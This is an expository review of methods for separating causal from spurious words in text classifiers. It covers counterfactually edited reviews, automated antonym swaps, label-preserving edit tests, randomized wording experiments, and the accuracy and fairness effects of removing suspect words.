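Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave people a target label and let them choose which words to change. They sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, and asked two crowd workers to edit each one so that the opposite label fitted. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and ended up with one revision for each of 2,440 reviews.

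This design suits star ratings well because it comes close to testing whether the same reviewer would have used a word after forming the opposite opinion.

Besides swapping adjectives, some workers put quotation marks around words to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating of 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Another changed a fictional world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". This edit leaves "fantastic" in a negative review, where a bag-of-words model will count it as evidence of a negative label.

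Two workers with the same review often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues found that, of the positions at least one worker had changed, both had changed an average of 42% in reviews of up to 50 words, 16% in the longest reviews and 26% overall. Several different sets of edits can therefore reverse the label of most reviews, and a word that one worker left alone may still be causal.

A simple count of the edited words can also mislead. When workers made positive reviews negative, "movie" and "film" were the two words they removed most often and also the two they inserted most often, probably because they rewrote whole phrases. The difference between the removed and inserted lists is more informative than either list alone. "Great", "good" and "love" were among the ten most removed words but not the ten most inserted, while "bad" was among the ten most inserted but not the ten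 most removed.

### Why unedited words lose their weight

Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on the reviews. Like logistic regression, it adds up one weight per word, although the weights are not log-odds. When they trained it on the original or the revised reviews alone, it gave high weights to words such as "romantic", "life", "both", "horror", "script" and "minutes". In the combined set, these words no longer predicted the label.

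Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If "horror" occurs in 100 original reviews, 70 of them negative, and the reviews without it are evenly split, its coefficient in a one-word logistic regression is ln(30/70) = −0.85. Workers revise all 100 reviews to reverse their labels but leave "horror" in place, so 70 of the revised reviews are positive. The combined set then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "horror", and the coefficient is zero. The same happens to any word that workers never add or remove, however strongly it correlated with the label before.

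The explanation does not fit every word on the researchers' list. They include "even" among the words that people never edit, but in their own counts it is one of the words that workers most often removed and inserted.

Equal counts also do not guarantee a coefficient of zero in a model with many words. Paired reviews remove the association between a confounded word and the label, but a suppressor, such as "horror" in the invented film data with "dark", may keep its weight.

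Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained the classifier on what remained. It labeled 57.8% of intact test reviews correctly, compared with 80.0% after training on the full reviews. The words workers had considered irrelevant carried some information about the label, but much less than the words they changed.

### The closest opposite match

Paying people to edit thousands of reviews is expensive, so Wang and Culotta automated the process in their second study. The program first has to decide which words to change. For each word with a large coefficient, it works as follows:

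1. Take a sentence that contains the word, remove the word, and represent the remaining context with BERT.
2. Search the sentences with the opposite label for the most similar context around a different high-coefficient word.
3. Repeat this for every sentence that contains the word, and keep only the best match.
4. Call the word causal if the similarity of that match exceeds 0.95.

The best match for "Fantastic film" was "Terrible film", with a similarity of 1.00. Both sentences and both labels are real, so the pair is close to a natural experiment. The method in the first study averaged over many matches, but here one good match is enough.

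The program selected 32 words for the film data, and human annotators had marked 27 of them (84%) as causal. For Kindle reviews, they had marked 19 of the 23 selected words (83%) as causal. Picking top words at random would have given about 28% for full film reviews, 40% for film sentences and 39% for Kindle sentences. However, the program misses most causal words. It found only 19 of the 76 near the top of the Kindle list, so failing to reach 0.95 is weak evidence that a word isn't causal.

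The similarity score is also a rough guide. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" have almost identical contexts and scored 0.977, but "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long" scored higher, at 0.998, despite their different structures. Because the program keeps only the best match, common words also have more chances to pass by luck, for instance through a sentence with the wrong label.

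### Swapping in antonyms

Next, the program replaces every causal word in a training text with an antonym and gives the new text the opposite label. In the sentence about the free book, for example, "boring" becomes "interesting" and the label becomes positive. Wang and Culotta added these new texts to the original ones and retrained the logistic regression. The coefficients changed as follows:

| Word | Original coefficient | After retraining |
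|---|---|---|
| "free" | −1.41 | −0.92 |
| "movie" | −0.24 | +0.03 |
| "awesome" | +0.58 | +1.84 |
| "terrible" | −1.28 | −2.34 |

The coefficients of the two non-causal words moved towards zero, and those of the two causal words moved away from it. Wang and Culotta also examined the texts that only the retrained classifier labeled correctly. In these texts, the coefficients of causal words had grown in magnitude by about 0.3 on average, while those of non-causal words had shrunk by 0.01 to 0.11.

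These changes don't test each word's effect on the label, because nobody read the new sentences and labeled them. The program reversed the label automatically when it replaced words on its list with their antonyms. If the list had included "Spielberg", with "Seagal" as its antonym, the program would have swapped the names and reversed those labels too, and both names would have stayed predictive. "Awesome" therefore rose partly because it was on the list.

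The program can only create a new version of a sentence that contains a word on its list, so the coefficient of −0.92 for "free" could remain even if the word has no causal influence. Suppose "free" occurs in 100 sentences, 80 of them negative, and sentences without it are evenly split. Its coefficient is ln(20/80) = −1.39. If the program adds reversed versions of 20 of the 100 sentences, 16 of them negative, "free" occurs in 36 positive and 84 negative sentences, and its coefficient is −0.85. The remaining weight comes from the 80 sentences that the program could not edit.

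The choice of antonyms is partly circular. To filter out bad suggestions from an online dictionary, the program accepts an antonym only if its coefficient in the original classifier has the opposite sign from that of the word it replaces. But the method is supposed to correct those coefficients. The filter would reject a causal antonym whose coefficient has the wrong sign, which is the kind of error worth fixing.

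An antonym may also not fit the sense a word has in a particular sentence. The program's antonyms for "fantastic" were "unimpressive" and "inferior", which work for "a fantastic film" but not for "a forest full of fantastic creatures". A reader might give the text about the forest the same label before and after the swap, but the program would record the label as reversed. Having people label a sample of the new sentences would show how often this happens.

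### Edits that keep the label

*UNMASK* reverses the logic. Its edits remove a suspicious pattern but keep the text's correct label, and the outcome is the change in a neural classifier's prediction. One language model, GPT-4o, proposes patterns and writes the edits. A program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model labels the edited text without seeing the intended label. If the two labels agree, the edit counts. The effect for each text is

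Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one that the pattern predicts. A pattern passes the test if removing it lowers this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01.

The main experiment used sentence pairs for natural language inference. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, nine passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern failed for both networks even though it predicted contradiction with an odds ratio of 10, which corresponds to a coefficient of 2.3 in a logistic regression with no other features. The pattern was a word such as "always" or "every" in the first sentence and one such as "never" or "no" in the second.

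The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that neither network relies on this pattern. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation in the second sentence, which passed. But the negation test had 421 pairs of texts, and this one had 27. Its p-values were 0.11 and 0.14, and by the paper's calculation it had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern, but this pattern is a poor example of that.

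### Why "great" can fail this test

For sentiment, no pattern passed the test. *UNMASK* found ten word patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. One was the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". Only five patterns in one collection and eight in the other had enough texts to test. Removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average.

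This does not show that "great" is non-causal. Changing "A great film" to "A film I would happily see again" removes "great" but keeps the praise, so a good classifier should still predict a positive label. Changing it to "A dreadful film" reverses the opinion, and a reader would reverse the label too. The replacement criterion for a causal word depends on the second kind of edit, but *UNMASK* rejects all such edits, so its test measures whether BERT's prediction depends on one particular way of expressing praise.

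The paper's main text gives much the same explanation, describing sentiment words as the form in which the label appears. An appendix, however, describes the patterns as correlations that the models have learned to ignore. The results don't establish this, because BERT could respond strongly to "great" and equally strongly to the praise that replaced it. The experiment also used only one network, trained once.

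Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" from toxic comments, while keeping them toxic, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. *UNMASK* therefore lists these words as a shortcut, although few words more plausibly cause a toxic label. BERT apparently struggles to recognize toxicity without the usual insults. The edits removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the figure overstates the effect of the insults alone.

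The test is better suited to words that should not matter. If an edit removes "Spielberg" and keeps the opinion, any systematic change in the prediction is a sign that the classifier relies on the name. Using the test this way requires someone to have already decided that the word is non-causal.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Some failures were subtle, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". In a test that depends on small changes in meaning, a 6% error rate could account for part of a small effect.

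### Randomly assigned wording

To learn how a word affects readers, researchers can randomly assign which version of a text each person sees. Political scientists have long used such experiments, mostly to study features such as tone or topic. *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016) combines the experiment with a statistical model that finds the influential features and estimates their effects together. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) warns that finding features and estimating their effects on the same data can lead to overfitting, and recommends splitting the data. For a list of coefficients, this means testing the top words on texts that weren't used to choose them, since some words reach the top by luck.

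Random assignment makes the groups of readers comparable, but it doesn't make the texts comparable. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), illustrate this with invented figures for campaign advertisements. There are two kinds of advertisement, which differ in whether they focus on policy:

| | Turnout without an attack | Turnout with an attack | Share of adverts without an attack | Share of adverts with an attack |
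|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 40% | 35% | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Second kind | 50% | 39% | 2/3 | 1/4 |

An attack on the opponent lowers turnout by 5 points in the first kind and 11 in the second. The two kinds are equally common overall, so the average effect is −8 points. But turnout averages 36.0% among people who saw an attack and 46.7% among the others, a difference of −10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points arise because attacks are more common in the kind of advertisement with lower turnout.

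*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a feature from the effect of the feature itself. Showing some people reviews with "refreshing" and others reviews without it measures the effect of the documents, which includes the effect of everything else that tends to accompany the word. Measuring the effect of the word itself requires changing "refreshing" and leaving the rest of the review alone.

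### A worked example: humility in political arguments

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, tried to measure the effect of a feature itself. They studied intellectual humility, which includes admitting uncertainty and respecting other views, in arguments about gun control, climate change and immigration. Three separate groups of people took part:

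- Writers produced 176 humble arguments and 167 arguments that were not humble.
- Editors reversed the humility of each argument and tried to preserve everything else.
- Evaluators rated the texts on five-point scales, for example for how aggressive, informative or persuasive they were.

One writer stated as fact that guns are "weapons of murder". The editor kept this colourful phrase but changed "I know" to "I believe" and "are" to "can be". Comparing the original with another writer's humble argument instead could have confused humility with a lack of colourful language.

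The estimate compares only versions of the same argument:

τ = (1/N) Σ (average rating of humble versions − average rating of other versions)

If a blunt argument averages 4 for aggressiveness and its two humble versions average 3 and 2.5, the humble versions have a mean of 2.75, and the argument contributes a difference of 2.75 − 4 = −1.25. Anything the edits preserved, such as the topic, cancels out. Tierney and colleagues collected 6,994 ratings of 1,830 texts. Humble language made arguments seem less aggressive, but also less informative and persuasive.

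To check whether the edits had worked, the researchers also had evaluators rate the humility of the texts from 0 to 100, and discarded the 6% of edited texts whose humility had moved in the wrong direction. This confirms that the remaining edits changed humility, but they may have changed other things too. A reader can judge whether they did by comparing the two versions, which is an advantage over making adjustments inside a neural network.

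The same design would work for a single word. An analyst could take 100 sentences containing "refreshing", have editors replace the word, and show the original and edited versions to different readers, who would label each sentence positive or negative. The difference between the labels in each pair can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the 95% interval for the average effect would extend at most about 20 percentage points either way. At the rates Kaushik and colleagues paid in 2019 (65 cents for an edit and 15 cents for checking a label), this would cost about $95 per word, which is affordable for ten disputed words but not for a whole vocabulary.

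### Checking statistical adjustment against the edits

Tierney and colleagues' pairs also provide an independent estimate of the effect, which the studies of real words such as "love" lacked. The researchers used this estimate to test methods that adjust for the rest of the text. They created 100 datasets by selecting texts and altering some ratings so that respectfulness confounded the comparison, then applied each method to every dataset.

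Weighting by propensity scores from a bag of words almost always gave an estimate close to that from the pairs. Two methods based on neural language models, including Gui and Veitch's, did not. Tierney and colleagues think that the networks' summaries of the texts had encoded humility, so humble texts no longer had comparable counterparts. With Gui and Veitch's method, every dataset contained at least one text with a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, although the researchers had designed the data to have good overlap.

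However, simple methods were not always better. An outcome model based on the same bag of words also missed the effect. Respectfulness may also be unusually easy to detect from individual words. The safest way to use such a comparison is to run the experiment for a few words, see which adjustment method reproduces the results, and then apply that method to the rest of the list.

### Edits that change too much

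Critics of editing point out that it is almost impossible to change only one thing in a text. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 experiments from two political science journals. In about 29 of them, the texts differed in some other way that could have affected the readers. About 47 used only one text per condition, so their results might not hold for other texts even if the edit changed nothing else.

They recommend using many texts for each condition, so that accidental differences vary and researchers can measure and adjust for them. They did this in an experiment on support for protesters in Hong Kong. In both runs of the experiment, telling people about existing US legal commitments substantially increased support.

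Changing a single word reduces the problem but does not remove it. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" measures the contrast between those two words, and replacing it with "long" would measure a different one, so it makes sense to use several plausible replacements and report the results for each. For "Spielberg", the replacements should include both admired and unpopular directors, because a reader might take a director's name as a hint about the film.

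Deleting a word avoids choosing a replacement but often leaves a sentence that nobody would write, such as "This was a free book that sounded to me". The broken grammar may then affect how readers or a neural network label the text. It doesn't affect a bag-of-words model, which ignores grammar. For human readers, deletion works only where the word is optional, as "free" is in that sentence.

Classifiers can detect even careful edits. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original reviews from revised ones. The linear classifier was right 67% of the time and BERT 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The edits had therefore changed something besides the opinion, perhaps because workers favoured certain words. To separate the effect of a word from the effect of editing, an analyst can have editors make neutral changes to some of the texts and check that readers' labels stay the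 same.

### Edits that change too little

The opposite problem arises when editors keep changing the same few words. Joshi and He (2021) analysed this with a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If editors change only some of the causal features, the model learns to ignore the rest, because they appear in texts with both labels, just as non-causal features do.

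For example, suppose 100 positive reviews contain both "brilliant" and "moving", and 100 negative reviews contain neither. Editors make the positive reviews negative by changing "brilliant" to "dull", and the negative ones positive by adding "brilliant", but leave "moving" unchanged. Across the original and edited reviews, "moving" occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so its coefficient in a one-word model is zero, like that of "horror" in the paired reviews. A word can therefore be causal even if its coefficient falls to zero after retraining on edited texts. Joshi and He prove that a model trained with edited texts can do worse than one trained without them when the edits cover too few of the causal features.

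Joshi and He found signs of this in real edits for natural language inference, where only 200 edits changed a negation, compared with 2,760 that replaced a short phrase. A network trained on pairs in which editors had only inserted words was 67.8% accurate on pairs in which they had replaced words. A network trained on the same number of ordinary examples was 75.2% accurate. The edits also strengthened an existing bias by making sentences with "no" or "not" even more likely to be contradictions than in the original data. Joshi and He did not test sentiment, but the people who edited the film reviews also favoured certain words, such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

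They suggest having language models generate a wider variety of edits and having people label the results. This would also replace assumed labels with observed ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) instead allows larger machine-written changes, which produce more natural and varied text.

Larger edits bring back the first problem, since a freely rewritten review differs from the original in many ways at once. Such edits may be useful for training a classifier, where covering many causal words matters more than isolating any of them. Small edits are better for judging one word on a list. Editors' narrow habits also matter less in that case, because the analyst has already told them which word to change.

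## What removing suspect words does to accuracy

Once people or an algorithm have judged a word non-causal, the analyst can keep it, drop it, shrink its coefficient, or retrain the classifier on texts in which the word no longer predicts the label. Keeping it does not reduce accuracy as long as new texts resemble the training texts. In the invented collection of 2,000 restaurant reviews, a classifier that sees only whether a review contains "drive-thru" gets 64% of the labels right, compared with 50% for guessing. If the fast-food restaurants improved and the others declined until their ratings swapped, the same classifier would get 36% right.

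### Dropping, shrinking and rebalancing

An analyst can drop a word by setting its coefficient to zero, or by deleting it from the vocabulary and refitting the model. After refitting, correlated words take on part of its weight. In the restaurant model, the coefficient for "burger" went from −1.53 to −1.82 after "drive-thru" was deleted, so the classifier still penalizes fast food through another word.

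Wang and colleagues masked words that crowd workers had judged non-causal, then tested a neural network on reviews from a different source from its training data. Masking the words only at test time changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Masking them during training changed it by −0.2 to +1.4 points across six pairs of collections. The largest gain, from 71.5% to 72.8%, came from training on kitchen reviews and testing on film sentences.

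Shrinking a suspect word's coefficient is a compromise between keeping the word and removing it. Paul suggested, but did not test, giving each word its own penalty based on the result of its matching test. In the earlier example with "waste" and "money", raising the ridge penalty on "money" alone from 0.5 to 5 changes the coefficient of "money" from −0.31 to −0.05 and that of "waste" from −0.48 to −0.63. Shrinking suits doubtful cases because a word can keep some weight if the data strongly support it, but the analyst has to decide how much more to penalize each suspect word.

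Rebalancing changes the training texts but keeps every word in the vocabulary. Suppose 80 positive and 20 negative reviews mention "Spielberg", and the other reviews are evenly split. The analyst could discard 60 of the positive reviews or count each negative one four times. Either way, the coefficient of "Spielberg" in a one-word model would be zero. Discarding reviews wastes data, while weighting makes the classifier depend heavily on the peculiarities of 20 reviews. Adding edited texts avoids both problems but creates new ones if the edits are clumsy or their labels are wrong.

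### Choosing words by matching

Paul compared the matching and chi-squared rankings by training logistic regressions on a growing share of the words in each. Each score below is the area under the resulting F1 curve, with a maximum of 1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Matching | Chi-squared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Doctors | 0.857 | 0.856 | +0.001 |
| Films | Films | 0.809 | 0.742 | +0.067 |
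| Products | Products | 0.823 | 0.828 | −0.004 |
| Doctors | Films | 0.680 | 0.666 | +0.014 |
| Doctors | Products | 0.667 | 0.637 | +0.030 |
| Films | Doctors | 0.651 | 0.550 | +0.101 |
| Films | Products | 0.666 | 0.492 | +0.174 |
| Products | Doctors | 0.780 | 0.785 | −0.005 |
| Products | Films | 0.830 | 0.825 | +0.005 |

Matching was better by 0.021 on average when the training and test reviews came from the same collection, and by 0.053 when they came from different ones. Most of the larger gain comes from the two classifiers trained on film reviews and tested on other collections. The other four transfers gained 0.011 on average, so the larger figure is weak evidence that matching finds words that keep their meaning across collections.

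The film classifiers also gained 0.067 on film reviews, where the old correlations still held, so avoiding words that mislead on new data cannot explain that gain. Matching may have chosen words that overlapped less with each other, which could also explain part of the improvement on doctor and product reviews. Paul also tuned two settings of the matching method for each collection, while the chi-squared test had none to tune. The sentiment classifiers had no penalty on large coefficients, so the choice of words may have mattered more than it would with ordinary software, which usually applies one.

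Matching also did not help with every short list. With at most 20 words, it scored 0.617 on film reviews, while chi-squared scored 0.692, because matching's top film words were mostly positive. The choice of training reviews could matter more than the choice of test. The classifier trained on product reviews scored higher on film reviews than the one trained on film reviews.

### Majority and minority groups

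Average accuracy over all test texts doesn't show which texts are classified better after words are removed and which are classified worse. In their first study, Wang and Culotta therefore built two groups of sentences. In the minority group, a non-causal word points to the wrong label, such as "Spielberg" in a negative sentence. In the majority group, the non-causal word points to the right label. They then removed words in order of their predicted probability of being non-causal.

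Removing suspect words raised the AUC in the minority group by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. In the majority group, the AUC fell by about 20 points for both kinds of review. The combined score gradually declined because the majority group was larger.

For accuracy, removal pays off overall when the minority group's share of new texts exceeds

loss in the majority group / (loss in the majority group + gain in the minority group)

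With a loss of 20 points and a gain of 30, that share is 40%. (AUC scores do not average in quite this way, so the figure is only a rough guide for the Kindle data.)

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) reports an experiment in which a neural network saw images of two handwritten digits and had to name the left one. An extra input gave the identity of the right digit, which matched the left one in 90% of images. Removing that input raised accuracy from 53.4% to 64.1% where the digits differed and lowered it from 96.6% to 94.8% where they matched. With those changes, overall accuracy would stay the same if the digits differed in 1.8/(1.8 + 10.7), or 14%, of images. They differed in only 10%, so overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%.

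A gain in minority-group accuracy after removing a word does not confirm that the word is non-causal. Setting a positive coefficient to zero lowers the score of every text that contains the word, so predictions for negative texts with the word can only improve and those for positive texts can only get worse. This happens whether the word is causal, like "wonderful", or not, like "Spielberg". A better sign is that, for film reviews, removing words in Wang and Culotta's order helped the minority group much more than removing top words at random.

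Their results for toxicity are harder to interpret. Accuracy in the minority group rose by up to 20 points for comments and 30 for tweets, but that group contained only harmless texts, and the researchers removed only words that pointed towards toxicity. Removing such words makes a classifier more likely to label any text harmless, and a classifier that labelled every text harmless would be 100% accurate in this group.

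### Retraining on texts with reversed labels

In their second study, Wang and Culotta also measured how adding the antonym swaps to the training texts affected accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy on the original texts, then on texts that people had edited to reverse the label.

| Added training texts | Film reviews | Film sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% / 61.5% | 71.1% / 60.5% | 88.8% / 51.4% |
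| Antonyms for words the program judged causal | 74.2% / 74.4% | 68.5% / 66.0% | 86.6% / 62.4% |
| Antonyms for top words people judged causal | 76.0% / 81.8% | 67.9% / 69.6% | 88.2% / 66.2% |
| Antonyms for all words people judged causal | 77.3% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| Texts edited by people | 81.8% / 86.9% | 70.5% / 76.2% | not available |

Every kind of added text improved accuracy on the edited tests, by 5.5 to 25.4 percentage points. The antonyms always lowered accuracy on the original texts, by 0.6 to 13.6 points. The smallest and largest losses both come from the Kindle sentences, so the size of the loss depends on which words the program swaps. About 100 causal words gave most of the benefit, probably because the rest were rare or appeared alongside words the program had already swapped.

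In the edited tests, every word the editors left unchanged now appears with the opposite label, which is a more extreme shift than most changes of source. By the same break-even calculation, swapping all the causal words would raise overall accuracy on film reviews if more than 15% of new texts resembled the edited ones. For Kindle sentences, the threshold would be 40%, or about 4% for swapping only the top words.

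Human editing barely reduced accuracy on the original texts, which suggests that the loss can be avoided. But people working on the same task had edited both the training and the test reviews, so a classifier could have gained from learning the editors' favourite words.

The added texts also made the training sets larger, so Wang and Culotta repeated the experiment with sets of the original size. They described the changes as minor, within 4 points, but their table shows larger ones. With antonyms for words the program had chosen, accuracy on original film reviews was 64.8% instead of 74.2%. Accuracy on edited texts still improved, but accuracy on original texts fell much more when the new texts replaced old ones.

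An LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order, showed the same pattern. Adding antonyms for all the causal words raised its accuracy on edited Kindle sentences from 64.2% to 84.0% and lowered it on the original ones from 90.8% to 86.4%. This trade-off was better than logistic regression's, perhaps because a model that uses word order can learn more from the swapped sentences.

### Rebalancing toxic comments

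Research since 2024 has mostly tested rebalancing on neural networks. A common test is CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups of people they mention. Researchers divide the comments by label and by group, compute accuracy for each combination, and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) gives more weight to the kinds of text that a first round of training got wrong, and pushes the network to rely on internal features that score highly for necessity and sufficiency. *UNMASK* uses the patterns that passed its editing test to build a balanced sample, then retrains only the network's last layer, a logistic regression on the network's internal features. The table also includes results that *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports for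 older methods.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Extra weight on texts a first model got wrong | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| The same, retraining only the last layer | 89.8% | 68.7% |
| Pulling texts with the same label together | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Training hardest on the worst group | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained on groups labeled by hand | 87.2% | 70.1% |
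| Zhou and Zhu | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| *UNMASK* | 91.0% | 71.8% |

Ordinary training gave slightly different results in the other two papers (92.6% and 57.4% for Zhou and Zhu, 92.6% and 59.0% for *UNMASK*). The methods improve worst-group accuracy by similar amounts, but they lower average accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. An analyst choosing among them should therefore compare average accuracy closely, even when the aim is to improve accuracy in the worst group.

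Average accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier works. By Zhou and Zhu's counts, 89% of the training comments are harmless. If the test comments have a similar mix, a program that labeled every comment harmless would have a higher average accuracy than the method that uses hand-labeled groups, but it would miss every toxic comment.

Results on other texts varied. For natural language inference, Zhou and Zhu raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 75.2%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.7%. On restaurant and other business reviews that a program had rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.7% and average accuracy from 92.0% to 92.6%. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, so small differences may be chance. *UNMASK* found that retraining the last layer was the best method for toxic comments, but for natural language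 inference it was no better than ordinary training.

### Why dropping an irrelevant word can lower accuracy

Removing a word can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the word is irrelevant. An article on Khani and Liang's work from the Stanford AI Lab gives three possible reasons, each with its own remedy. The remaining features may be too vague to determine the label, which calls for better features. The removal may damage useful features, which calls for a more precise method of removal. Or the training data may lack variety, which calls for more diverse examples.

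Khani and Liang study the lack of variety with a small linear regression. The true label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and an irrelevant feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and the fitting procedure returns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Without s, the weights on z₁ and z₂ are 2 and 0. With s, the procedure can split the weight between z₁ and s, giving 1 to each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The prediction is then z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, the prediction is exactly right, even though the training data contained no information about z₂. If α is −2, the prediction is worse than one that ignores z₂. Removing s therefore raises the error when α is between 0 and 4 and lowers it when α is outside that range.

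A text classifier faces a similar problem when new reviews contain words of praise that were not in its training data. It has no coefficients for those words, but a familiar name may still help it predict the correct label. In Khani and Liang's experiment with digits, keeping the extra input helped less as they added training examples.

They also prove that removing the irrelevant feature can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features, even when the dataset is balanced so that the feature is independent of the label in both training and test data. The proof covers linear regression with fewer examples than features, which is also common when the vocabulary is large and the collection of texts is small.

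Removing one irrelevant feature can increase reliance on another. In an example with two such features, each has a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1. Similarly, an analyst who deletes only "spielberg" may find that "steven" takes over its whole coefficient.

### What a change in accuracy cannot prove

Better accuracy after a shift does not prove that the remaining words are causal. In one of *UNMASK*'s comparisons, the researchers used a simple word statistic to pick ten words associated with the labels of the toxic comments, and all ten were insults. They then used a method that discourages a network from relying on a given list of patterns. With the list of insults, worst-group accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 59.0% after ordinary training and 66.0% with *UNMASK*'s own patterns. Discouraging reliance on insults therefore improved accuracy, even though insults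 are among the most plausible causes of a toxic label.

Tests on another subject have a similar weakness because they favor words that are useful across subjects. "Typo" is a genuine complaint about a Kindle book, but it doesn't help classify film reviews. A selection method could drop "typo" and keep "money", and accuracy on film reviews might not reveal the mistake.

Unchanged accuracy does not prove that the dropped words were non-causal either. *UNMASK* rebalanced film reviews using patterns that included words such as "superb" and "excellent", and accuracy went from 92.1% to 91.9%. Reviews contain many signs of the writer's opinion, so a classifier can often stay accurate with less weight on some of them. The experiment used one training run. Its test reviews were similar to the training ones, so it does not show how the classifier would perform on different kinds of reviews.

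Accuracy can stay the same while the coefficients change substantially. In the invented film data, "dark" has a coefficient of −1.79 when "horror" is in the model and −1.24 without it. Both models classify a review as negative whenever it contains "dark", so both are 65% accurate. Someone who judged "horror" by its effect on accuracy would conclude that it made no difference.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the removed words were causal. Accuracy on Wang and Culotta's majority group fell by about 20 points when they removed words such as names and genres, simply because those words had been good predictors.

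### Choosing by purpose

Keeping non-causal words usually makes sense when the classifier will be used on texts like the training texts, provided that its errors do not harm people. The analyst should still leave out very rare words and test the classifier on recent texts from time to time, because new texts can stop resembling the training texts.

If the classifier will be used on text from a new source, even a small labeled sample from that source is more useful than a theory about which words are causal. The analyst can fit the model with and without the suspect words and compare accuracy on the sample. Without a sample, the best candidates for removal are words whose associations with the label seem most likely to change, such as names, brands and products. When the annotators disagree about a word, shrinking its coefficient is safer than deleting the word. Words like "not" should stay,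 preferably in phrases that include the neighbouring words.

A fairness test should count false positives and false negatives for each group. Khani and Liang trained a logistic regression on Wikipedia comments that mentioned one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". The model was 90.1% accurate with the terms included, but only 74.9% accurate when a comment counted as correct only if its label stayed right whichever of the terms it contained. Removing the terms gave 89.0% on both measures, so ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.1 points and predictions no longer depended on which group a comment named.

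However, the average hides a serious loss of accuracy on some toxic comments. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on harmless ones but fell by 40 on toxic ones. Gay people would see fewer harmless comments removed but more abuse left up. *UNMASK* found a similar trade-off when it compared its patterns with the list of insults, using the same training method for both. For all eight groups, its patterns gave better accuracy on harmless comments and worse accuracy on toxic ones.

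Unlabeled comments can recover some of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang had the classifier with identity terms label thousands of extra comments, then trained a classifier without the terms on both those labels and the original ones, which reached 89.6% accuracy. They attribute part of the remaining loss to the data, since some comments are toxic only towards certain groups and some of the raters' labels were biased.

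A smaller accuracy gap between groups does not by itself show that a classifier has improved, because accuracy may have fallen for both groups. Wang and colleagues classified biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians, using data in which most surgeons were men. Masking gendered words during training cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but accuracy fell from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and slightly for men. The original 99.5% overstated how well the classifier worked for women, because guessing that a woman was not a surgeon was nearly always right in this data. Wang and colleagues did not report accuracy for female surgeons, which would be a more useful measure.

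An analyst making a scientific claim about language usually shouldn't delete suspect words before fitting the model, because they may act as controls for other words, as "horror" does for "dark". The analyst should keep these words in the model, leave them out of the list of proposed causes, and support any claim about the remaining words with matched or edited texts.
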